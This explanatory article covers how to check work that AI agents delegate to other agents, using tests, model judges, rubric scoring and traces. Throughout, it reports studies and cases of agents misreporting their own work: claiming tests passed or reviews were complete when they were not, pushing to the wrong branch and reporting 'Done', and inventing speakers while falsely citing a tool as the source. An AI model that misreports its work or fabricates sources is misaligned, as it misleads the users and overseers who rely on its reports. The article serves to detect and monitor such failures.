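# Checking delegated AI work with quality judges and trace analysis

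## What does checking delegated AI work involve?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and chooses each action based on the last result. Agents now often hand parts of their work to other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research feature this way, with one agent coordinating the search and several others working in parallel. Checking delegated AI work means finding out whether the work an agent returns is good enough to use.

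The agent that holds the whole task is the lead agent, or lead. A worker agent, or worker, carries out a part and reports back. A delegation is one hand-off, from the lead's instructions to the worker's returned result, and the instructions themselves are the brief: the objective, the materials, the constraints and the acceptance criteria, meaning the conditions under which the work counts as done. (Many papers write "orchestrator" for the lead and "subagent" or "executor" for the worker.)

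### One delegation, from brief to report

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells a lead agent that customers are still using discount codes that should no longer work, and asks it to sort this out and draft a note for the support team. The lead reads the code, decides there is a bug, and hands the repair to a worker. It tells the worker that the checkout accepts expired discount codes, and instructs it to correct the check in the checkout module, leave the database alone, and treat the job as done when the tests pass.

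The worker opens the module, finds a date comparison that uses the wrong time zone, changes two lines and runs the tests. Then it reports that the checkout now refuses expired codes and that all tests pass. A step is one action and its result, such as the command that runs the tests and the output "48 passed". The trace is the ordered record of the whole run, including its messages, tool calls, results, hand-offs and costs. The lead usually sees only a short, confident report.

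The work behind the report may be faulty. For example, the shop's phone app may have its own copy of the expiry check, which the worker never touched and no test covers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes similar real cases. In one, an agent had to add a dropdown to a web page. It changed one form, got the program to build and announced that all changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still had plain text boxes. In another, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done". The pull request (a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before it is added) still lacked the changes, and the agent fixed this only after the user questioned the report.

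A report can also be false when the work is fine. If the shop has 600 tests and the worker ran only the 48 that belong to the checkout module, "all tests pass" is unsupported even if the repair is perfect. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. The problem was more common under test conditions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not touch every file, even though a single line unique to a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A lead may not catch this by itself. Smyth and colleagues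 cite Anthropic's own admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The brief can also be wrong. Suppose the manager had meant single-use codes that customers had already redeemed. Then the lead guessed wrong when it briefed the worker about expiry dates, and the worker, who never saw the manager's message, fixed a real but different bug. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with questions as simple as a book's release year. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its worker to look up a song of the same name, and the worker answered 2015, the song's release year. For books too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, only 4–6% of the details it added to its briefs about the medium (book, film or song) were correct. Across four models and four sets of questions, agents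 that had to delegate averaged 0.66 on facts this recent, while single agents that did their own searching averaged 0.75. Both averaged 0.77 on older facts.

Some guessing is unavoidable, because people rarely spell out what they want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes how human users delegate in broad, under-specified language and leave the agent to interpret it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that a brief should include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The grading instructions in *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as leads, reward tasks that are "concrete, bounded, and actionable" and mark down vague ones such as "check this". The shop's brief would do fairly well by these standards, but it is still wrong, and nobody can see that without comparing it with the manager's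 message.

### Four kinds of check

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that carry out digital work, write an assessment as a function:

$$S_t = V(T, E_0, \tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

$T$ is the task, including its constraints and completion conditions. $E_0$ is the state of the files and applications at the start, and $E_t$ is their state at time $t$. $\tau_{0:t}$ is the observable sequence of actions and feedback in between, $O_t$ is the outcome so far, and $S_t$ is the resulting assessment. In practice, few checks use all five inputs, and the missing inputs account for much of what a check fails to catch.

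A deterministic test is a program that runs the changed software on chosen inputs and compares the output with a value specified in advance. In the shop, a test could create a code that expired yesterday, try to pay with it and check that it is refused. Where such a test exists, it gives firm evidence for little effort, but it covers only the cases someone thought of, and here nobody thought of the phone app. Many results, such as the note to the support team, also have no single right output to compare against. In the position paper *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) argues that the scarce skill in working with agents is spotting "the plausible-but-wrong output that a deterministic test would never flag".

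A judge is a model, separate from the producing agent's run, that assesses the work and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, a preference between two results or a written critique. It decides whether the work meets stated criteria, as far as the material it receives allows, so it can assess the support note as well as the code. A judge that receives only the brief ($T$) and the report ($O_t$) cannot learn that the worker ran 48 tests out of 600. If its $T$ is the lead's brief and not the manager's message, even a careful judge will pass the expiry repair. Some judges run their own checks and base their verdicts on the results; *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) is named after such judges.

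Trace analysis is the examination of $\tau_{0:t}$ by a program, a model or a person. It shows what the agents did and in what order, so the 48 tests would be visible immediately. Smyth and colleagues, for example, combined trace analysis with a judge. A program went through the recorded tool calls and listed the files whose contents had reached the agent, so this step didn't depend on a model's reading of the trace. The judge then received the list and the agent's final report, but not the trace, and classified the report as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. However, a trace records what happened and may contain little about what should have happened. The worker's trace in the shop could show no errors even if the repair was the wrong one.

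Human reviewers can use all five inputs, as well as knowledge that isn't in $T$. For example, only the manager knows which codes she meant. A person decides whether the result is what the requester wanted and whether to take responsibility for it. Alenezi insists that human engineers must keep this responsibility, however much of the work agents do.

All four can take place before or after the work is accepted. Before acceptance, the lead waits for the result and then uses the work, sends it back or has it redone, so the check has to be quick. It can use only the evidence that exists at that point. Analysis afterwards covers finished runs, often a great many, to find out why some failed and what to change next time. It can also use later evidence, such as the manager's complaint a week on. Yang and colleagues did both. To sort false claims into types, they started from cases in which a developer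 had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. When they built an automatic detector, they withheld everything that came after the report, since a detector used before acceptance would not have it.

Faults discovered late take extra work to resolve. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out a challenged claim took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). An accepted fault can also spoil later work. Alenezi gives the standard calculation. If a task needs $n$ dependent steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$, which is about 0.36 for $p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$. This assumes the steps fail independently, which real ones often don't, so the figure is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

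### Counting a check's mistakes

Checks make mistakes of their own, in both directions. Take 100 runs, of which 20 are faulty, and an invented judge that flags 23.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. Recall should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a judge that flagged every run would have a recall of 100%. A lead that relies on this judge should also check the "passed" column, which shows that 5 of the 77 runs it will accept (6.5%) are faulty.

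Precision depends on how common faults are, even when the judge stays exactly the same. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of faulty runs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If the workers improve until only 4 runs in 100 are faulty, the same judge's precision drops from 65% to about 24%, so about three in four of its flags are false alarms. Precision measured on a test set full of planted faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where faults may be much rarer.

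Yang and colleagues tested their detector on 2,356 individual claims, rather than whole runs, from 409 reports sampled without regard to whether anything was wrong. It detected false or unsupported claims with 86.98% recall and 90.93% precision, and it flagged about 2.2% of the sound claims. The same underlying model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, reached 59.71% recall and 78.75% precision. The detector's results are good, but they depend on human annotations that someone could dispute. In one report, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed. This was scored as a false alarm because the annotators accepted the claim as what the command normally does, but a stricter annotator would have counted the flag as correct.

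### Why human review does not keep up

Every automated check makes errors like these, but people can't read everything themselves. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline of 21.2. How much of that increase AI caused is uncertain (the paper's main estimate is 1.46 times), but the pull requests needed review whatever the cause. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

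The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

It is less clear whether this did any harm. He and colleagues call the share of pull requests that developers merged "essentially flat", although by their own figures it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. So there was no sudden surge in bad code that these measures could detect, but the researchers warn that the measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one firm, which was keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers spent on it.

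Evidence from elsewhere is patchier. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may well have looked without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 224 organizations and reports that the rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. This evidence is too weak to show that people everywhere accept AI work without checking it. The evidence that people have limited capacity to review is firmer, and pull requests understate the problem because they are the part of the work that reaches people, while hand-offs between agents mostly don't. When Smyth and colleagues let agents choose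 whether to delegate, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs.

Reviewers would not find every failure by reading more, either. Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. An imperfect automated check can change which runs people read. A reviewer with time for 23 of the 100 runs in the table would come across between four and five faulty ones on average by picking at random, and 15 by reading the ones the judge flagged.

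## How does a judge turn an output into a score?

In its simplest form, a judge works only from the material in its prompt. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the work under assessment, $C$ is everything supplied alongside it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. $C$ may include the task, a rubric (the written criteria by which the judge scores), a reference answer, examples of graded work or part of the trace. A judge of this kind can't open a file or look anything up, though others can.

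### One judgement, step by step

Suppose the lead in the online shop asks a second worker to write the support note. Under the brief, the note must be at most 200 words, explain which codes the checkout now refuses, and include a reply staff can send to customers. It must not promise refunds, because the manager has not approved any.

A program assembles the judge's prompt before the judge runs. Microsoft's *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems*, a training unit for developers, lists four parts: a rubric that defines what the scores mean, the context, the criterion to assess and the output format. For delegated work, the context should include the manager's original message as well as the brief. It can also include a reference answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of models on German legal cases, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution,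 always in that order, and is not told where the candidate's solution came from.

The judge then applies the rubric and writes its reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason written after the score cannot influence the score, although some models reason before they start the reply. Microsoft's sample prompt asks for the score first. One of the prompts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) asks for "a short reason that agrees with your binary decision", so the judge will justify its decision whether or not the decision was sound.

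The judge has to return its verdict in a fixed structure, such as "met" or "not met" for each criterion with a reason, so that a program can read it. How the program handles a reply it can't read also affects the score. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now retiring, specifies a default of 0 for any reply that isn't a number, so good work gets a 0 if the judge breaks the format. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, and the program should record that answer separately from a fail.

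Next, the program combines the criteria into one score and compares it with a threshold. In *BenGER*, the points add up to 100 and a solution passes at 50, which follows the convention of German state law examinations. A benchmark can stop there, but a lead has to accept the work, return it for rework or escalate it to a person. If the judge found a fault that the worker can fix, the lead can send the note back with the reason. If the judge answered "Unknown", the worker may have nothing useful to change, so a person should look at it.

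Disagreement between judges is another reason to escalate. Microsoft's example runs three judges, averages their scores and asks for human review if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 3 points on a ten-point scale. Scores of 9, 9 and 5 average 7.7 and would pass a threshold of 7, but the 4-point gap triggers human review. Reworked notes need a new verdict. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage professional projects, reuses an old verdict only if the work, the requirements and the evidence are unchanged. A lead needs to limit the rounds of rework, or a worker that can't meet a criterion will keep trying at the shop's expense.

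### From single scores to checklists

The common scoring formats come from work on chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had models grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The judge either scored a single answer or compared two and chose the better one or a tie. In both formats, it could also see a reference solution.

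An absolute score suits most delegations, because the lead usually has one result and needs to know whether it is good enough. However, absolute scores miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warned that they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison works better for small differences, for instance when two workers have done the same job, but the better result may still be unusable. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for 10 results to 4,950 for 100.

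Reference answers help when a task has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. In at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 had to work out its own solution before grading, the failures fell to 6. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then saw that solution as a reference, they fell to 3. Ten questions are very few and GPT-4 is an old model, so the figures won't carry over to current judges, but the experiment does show that a model can write a useful reference. For the support note, a reference could do harm, because a judge might mark down a better note for being different.

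Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, put more structure into the absolute score. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method, the model first writes out the steps it would take to assess, say, the coherence of a summary. Then, instead of taking the one score the model prints, a program averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ that the model gives each:

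$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)}$$

If the model gives a 3 a probability of 0.3, a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.1, the weighted score is 3.8, although the printed score would most likely be 4. Weighting can separate pieces of work that would otherwise tie. The guide then divides by 5 to bring the score to at most 1. The worst possible work therefore scores 0.2 and a middling 3 becomes 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 is more lenient than it looks.

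Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same approach applied to delegated work. A judge scored research results on five criteria, checking whether the claims matched the sources, the citations supported the claims, the result covered everything requested, the sources were good, and the agent had used the right tools a reasonable number of times. The judge returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail. It worked especially well when the question had a clear answer that the judge could check.

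Google now offers adaptive rubrics, which are pass/fail tests written for each case. A model writes the tests from the test case, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools. A model then grades the agent's trace against each test and gives a reason. Google Cloud illustrates the method with a request for a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article on renewable energy. The generated tests check that the response summarizes the article, has exactly four sentences and keeps an optimistic tone. The sample response passes the first two tests but fails on tone because it ends by mentioning problems with the grid, so it scores 66.7%.

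Case-specific checklists suit delegation well because every brief is different and a failed test shows the worker what to fix. But the score depends on the quality of the list. In Google Cloud's example, four cheerful sentences about a different article would also score 66.7%. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a judge cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. The paper attributes the difficulty more to choosing the right criteria from a large pool of candidates than to generating them.

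### Writing the criteria

*GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, calls for rubric items that are clear, measurable and independent of one another, and that each test one thing. "The note is accurate and friendly" tests two things, so a judge has no right answer for a note that is accurate but curt.

If a criterion is scored on a scale, the points on the scale need descriptions. Microsoft's ten-point rubric gives 8–9 for a task "mostly completed" and 5–7 for one "partially completed", which leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which uses judges to assess plans for teaching programming, describes concrete behavior at 5, 3 and 1 and treats 2 and 4 as points in between. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and says vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. It also says the task description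 should make clear everything the grader checks. For the shop, a ban on refunds therefore belongs in the brief as well as in the rubric, or the worker can fail for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

Prohibitions need care because a score of 1 can mean opposite things. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, a criterion such as "promises no refund" gets a 1 if the promise is absent. In *DeliverBench*, criteria with negative weights get a 1 if the failure has occurred, and the program then deducts points. Either convention works, but writing a rubric for one and adding up its scores under the other would reward the fault.

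Published advice differs on whether one judge should assess all the criteria or each criterion should have its own. In 2025, Anthropic tried several judges for its Research system and found that a single call with a single prompt was the most consistent and agreed best with human graders. In a later guide, however, Anthropic recommends an isolated judge for each criterion, and Microsoft says a single prompt that covers everything gives unreliable results. None of these three sources publishes figures for the comparison, so there is little evidence for choosing one approach over the other. Separate judges cost more, but they keep a poor result on one criterion from affecting the others. A team could try both approaches on work that people have already graded.

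### When a good average hides a failure

Many systems combine criteria with a weighted average. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday questions, uses

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of criterion $r$, and $y_r$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the lead's rubric for the support note has four criteria and a threshold of 0.80, and the worker has added a friendly line saying that the shop will refund anyone affected.

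| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains which codes the checkout refuses | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Gives staff a reply they can send | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Uses plain, polite language | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Promises no refund | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.85 |

The judge has made no mistake, and the note still passes. If the lead accepts it, support staff will start promising money that the manager never agreed to pay. Real rubrics can have the same problem. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, has 129 weighted criteria. The accuracy of the final calculation carries more weight than any other, but that is still only 10.36% when all of them apply. On the weights alone, a spreadsheet with the wrong answer and no other fault would score almost 90%. (In practice, whatever made the answer wrong would probably cost points elsewhere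 too.)

A mandatory criterion solves this without requiring changes to the other criteria's weights. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, multiplies the weighted average by $G$, which is 1 if the work meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. If "promises no refund" is mandatory, the note scores 0 × 0.85 = 0, and the lead sends it back with an instruction to remove the promise.

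*KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unstated problems in professional work, uses a version with tiers. Work that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Otherwise it scores

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{i}$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{i}$ are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. Each mandatory criterion has to correspond to a specific failure with a real consequence. This is a sensible rule, because people who disagree about the ideal note can still agree that staff shouldn't promise unauthorized refunds.

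Softer methods help less. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) combines its dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary weighted average. If the note hints at a refund, and the judge gives it 40 out of 100 on that criterion and full marks on the rest, the weighted average is 91 and the geometric mean is about 87, so the note passes either way. According to the paper, the geometric mean limits how much high scores can offset a low one but still allows some offsetting, and separate blocking rules handle critical faults. *AgentPex*, a trace-checking tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), caps the total at the lowest score on any critical criterion. If the refund criterion were marked critical, the note would get 40.

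The way sentence-level verdicts are combined can greatly change the score. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* lists a "grounding" metric that drops to 0 if the context fails to support even one sentence, and a "hallucination" metric that returns the share of sentences that pass. The two metrics use somewhat different evidence, but a twenty-sentence reply with one unsupported sentence would get 0 from a rule like the first and 0.95 from a rule like the second.

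Mandatory criteria have their own drawbacks. If a judge wrongly fails sound work on each of five such criteria 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, about 14% of sound work scores zero. Zeros also hide progress. Anthropic argues for partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at once. *KWBench* objects that partial credit rewards fluency in work that is simply wrong. The two positions suit different uses. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is improving needs partial scores, while a lead deciding whether to use one piece of work needs to know whether it passed every mandatory criterion. Storing the verdict on each criterion provides both.

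### Which checks belong in code

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible and with a model where necessary. Code is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. A program can count the words in the support note or the four sentences in Google Cloud's example, run tests, or compare the database before and after a repair. If the note is 260 words long, the lead can send it back without running a judge.

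The refund criterion is harder to check with a program. A search for the word "refund" would reject a note that tells staff not to offer refunds, and it would miss "you'll get your money back". This criterion needs a judge, as do clarity and tone.

Where a code check and a judge both apply to a criterion, the rubric should specify which one decides. *Bank-World* ties some of its criteria to a code check, and if that check fails, the criterion fails whatever the judge's verdict. Other checks only supply evidence. All 25 criteria about required actions are mandatory and tied to code, which makes sense for a bank because whether the agent made a transfer is a yes-or-no fact.

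Code-based graders can also be wrong, usually because they are too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the test and a less restrictive setup for the agent. Anthropic also warns against checks that require specific tool calls in a set order, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

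### Keeping scores comparable

A score of 0.85 has meaning only in relation to the judge that gave it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines the effect of replacing the judge model while keeping the prompt and threshold fixed. Switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new judge gave 93% of proposals a single score, so rescaling cannot recover a ranking among them.

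The judge's prompt also affects the score. *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model and 0–4 scale but told the judge to save 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A team unaware of such a change might conclude that its workers were getting worse.

Rubrics may matter even more. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), different Claude models applying the same checklists agreed on 97.0–98.1% of 4,806 individual checks. But when a model revised a rubric over several rounds with nothing to catch bad changes, the results collapsed under every judge. The close agreement between judges seems to conflict with the Mistral result, where the model made a huge difference. One likely reason is that narrow checks leave less room for interpretation than an overall score, although the Claude models may also be more alike.

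Anyone who compares scores over time should keep the judge model, prompt, rubric and threshold the same, and record their versions with each verdict. This may mean overriding a default, since Google Cloud's metrics use the latest version unless the user pins an older one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some vendors' model names are aliases that can come to refer to a different model. In that study, every judge therefore re-scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. A lead that has to change judges can likewise have the old and new ones score the same finished work. If two workers do the same task, the judge should also apply the same generated rubric to both.

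*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts on the same work vary even when its version stays the same. If one worker's note scores slightly higher than another's, the lead should have both notes judged again before preferring either.

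## How is a delegation recorded in a trace?

Much of the information needed to judge delegated work has to come from a trace, and someone has to set up the system to record one. The lead and the worker may run as separate programs on different machines, each with its own log. If three workers run at once, you can't tell from their separate logs which brief led to which report.

### Spans and their identifiers

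A trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a whole delegation. A span has a name, a start time, a duration, a status and attributes. The attributes hold details such as the arguments of a tool call or the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that model providers charge by).

Every span in a run has the same trace ID and its own span ID. Every span except the first also has a parent span ID, which is the ID of the operation that started it. A program can use these IDs to rebuild the run as a tree, even if it receives the spans out of order.

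The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives a sample span for a tool that searches software issues. The span records that the search took 1,247 milliseconds, had the status "ok", found 10 issues and cost an estimated $0.0021. The status shows only that the search ran. AAIF points out that a run can finish without errors after calling the wrong tool or working from stale data.

The table below shows an invented trace of the shop's repair. All nine spans share one trace ID, which the table leaves out. The prices are $2 per million tokens read by a model and $10 per million written, plus $0.006 for the rented machine on which the worker runs the tests.

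| Span | Parent | Operation | Content | Tokens in / out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Lead's run | The manager's message and the final answer | | |
| 2 | 1 | Lead's model call | Decision to delegate, with the brief | 6,000 / 400 | $0.016 |
| 3 | 1 | Delegation | The brief and the worker's report | | |
| 4 | 3 | Worker's model call | Request to open the checkout module | 3,000 / 100 | $0.007 |
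| 5 | 3 | Tool call | Text of the checkout module | | $0 |
| 6 | 3 | Worker's model call | Command that changes two lines and runs the tests | 8,000 / 600 | $0.022 |
| 7 | 3 | Tool call | The changed lines and "48 passed" | | $0.006 |
| 8 | 3 | Worker's model call | The report, including "all tests pass" | 9,000 / 200 | $0.020 |
| 9 | 1 | Lead's model call | Decision to accept the repair | 7,000 / 100 | $0.015 |

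Span 7 shows the 48 tests, and no span records an agent opening the phone app's code. Span 1 holds the manager's message and span 3 holds the brief, so a reader can also see where the lead changed "codes that should no longer work" to "expired codes".

The parent links make it possible to work out what the delegation cost. If $D(d)$ is the set of spans below delegation $d$ in the tree and $c(s)$ is the cost of span $s$ by itself, then

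$$C(d) = \sum_{s \in D(d)} c(s)$$

For span 3, this adds up the costs of spans 4 to 8 and gives $0.055, or 64% of the run's $0.086 total. The lead's own model calls cost only $0.031. AAIF warns that a run with several agents can look cheap at the top level for this reason. It also warns that dollar amounts are estimates, since they depend on a price list that someone has to keep up to date. A comparison between delegation and a lead that does the repair itself should also count the $0.031, because the lead uses tokens to write the brief and read the report.

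A program that totals the tokens in a trace can easily count some of them twice. Most agent tracing builds on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for operations like those in the table. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts on the span for a call to a remote agent as well as on individual model calls. If span 3 carries the worker's total of 20,000 tokens in and 900 out, a program that adds up every span will count those tokens twice and put the run at $0.135.

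### Passing the trace from lead to worker

Spans 4 to 8 appear under span 3 only if the worker's program receives span 3's ID. When the lead's program starts the delegation, it creates span 3 and attaches the trace ID and span 3's ID to its request. The worker's program reads both IDs, gives its own spans the same trace ID and records span 3 as their parent. Engineers call this context propagation. If the request lacks the two IDs, the worker's program starts a new trace. Nothing then appears under span 3, and the $0.055 shows up in a separate run with no visible connection to the shop.

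These IDs usually follow a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, that uses a field named `traceparent`. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, now specifies the same field. A trace that starts in the agent's application can follow a tool call to the server that provides the tool and on to whatever that server calls, and a monitoring program can show all of it as one tree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several MCP libraries already passed the IDs along, but software from different makers can now rely on the field names because the specification fixes them.

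A companion field, `baggage`, lets developers send their own data with the IDs. AAIF advises keeping it small and leaving out prompts, users' text and passwords, because the data travels further than people expect.

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, adds that in systems with several agents, the calling agent should create the delegation span and each agent should have its own name. In the shop, the lead's program would therefore record the hand-off even if the worker crashed before logging anything. AAIF prefers to give each worker a separate trace with a link to the lead's. This keeps the lead's trace short enough to serve as an index to a run that may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, but a program that adds up the cost has to follow every link.

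### What a check needs from the trace

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It compares ways of logging by where a system records, what it records and how. A system can record at the level of the whole run, the individual model or tool call, or the communication between agents. The log may include the agents' identities and changing state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, written reasoning, and permissions.

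They found that existing systems record what a single agent does far more consistently than what passes between agents. Even when both agents in a delegation keep good logs, the record also has to show how those logs connect. Systems also record reasoning and permissions less often. A program can observe a tool call directly, but the permission behind it appears in the log only if someone has arranged to record it.

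People who keep a service running can manage with durations and error counts. Checking a delegation takes more.

| Record | What it would show in the shop |
|---|---|
| Full tool results | How many tests ran, and which ones |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether the worker could write to the database, which the brief told it to leave alone |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | Whether worse repairs began after a change of model or instructions |
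| Sources the agent read | Whether the worker opened the current checkout module or an old copy |
| Files and databases afterwards | Whether the change is in place and the database is intact |

AAIF's list of things to record from the first day includes most of this. For sources, AAIF suggests a "context receipt", which lists the IDs and versions of the documents and tools available to the model, but not their text.

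The last row needs a separate step because a trace records actions. Span 7 shows that the worker changed two lines, but not whether those lines are still there an hour later, after a second worker has edited the same file. A program can compare the files and the database before and after the run and save the differences with the trace. It could also record which branch holds the changes, which would have exposed the push to the wrong branch that Yang and colleagues describe.

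### When a real tool call supports a false answer

Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call your eval can't* (2026) shows why a check needs a tool's full result and not just the tool's name. Sentry sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in persuading people to read traces, but the facts of this case are simple. A Sentry developer built an assistant to help visitors plan their time at a conference, the AI Engineer World's Fair, and asked it to name some famous speakers. The system sent the question down a path with only one data tool, `getTracks`, which returns the name, color and short description of each conference track (a themed group of sessions), but no speakers.

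The assistant answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a founder of Stability AI who doesn't exist. When the developer asked where it got Altman's name, the assistant said it came straight from the official conference data, through a call to `getTracks`, which it claimed lists the speakers for each session.

The trace correctly listed `getTracks` among the tools the assistant used, but the returned data immediately shows that the answer wasn't based on conference data. A judge that received only the question, the answer and the list of tools could easily conclude otherwise.

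Once the developer understood the problem, a judge wasn't necessary. The developer kept the cheap model, changed the routing, tightened the prompt and wrote a test for names that appear in neither the tool's output nor the conference's table of speakers. To run such a test on past conversations, a team needs the tool's output in the trace. Sentry had it because the developer had turned on recording of inputs and outputs. With that setting off, the trace of an invented answer could look the same as the trace of a sound one. This is a single case with a cheap model, so it doesn't show how often such inventions happen.

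The assistant's explanation of its source was also false, so any reasoning in a trace calls for caution. A stated plan or reason is text that the model generated, and it may not reflect what led to the action. Some tools also add reasoning that the agent never wrote. Watson, described by Wang and colleagues, reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Reasoning can suggest where to look in a trace, but tool results are better evidence of what happened. For the same reason, AAIF recommends generating the summary of a run from the trace rather than from the agent's own account.

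### Recording from inside and from outside

Most of the systems Wang and colleagues reviewed record traces from inside the agent's software. To create a span for each model or tool call, a developer wraps the function that makes the call in a few lines of code, or uses a framework that does this automatically. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, produces traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Code inside the agent's program can identify which agent is acting and on which brief, but it records only wrapped operations.

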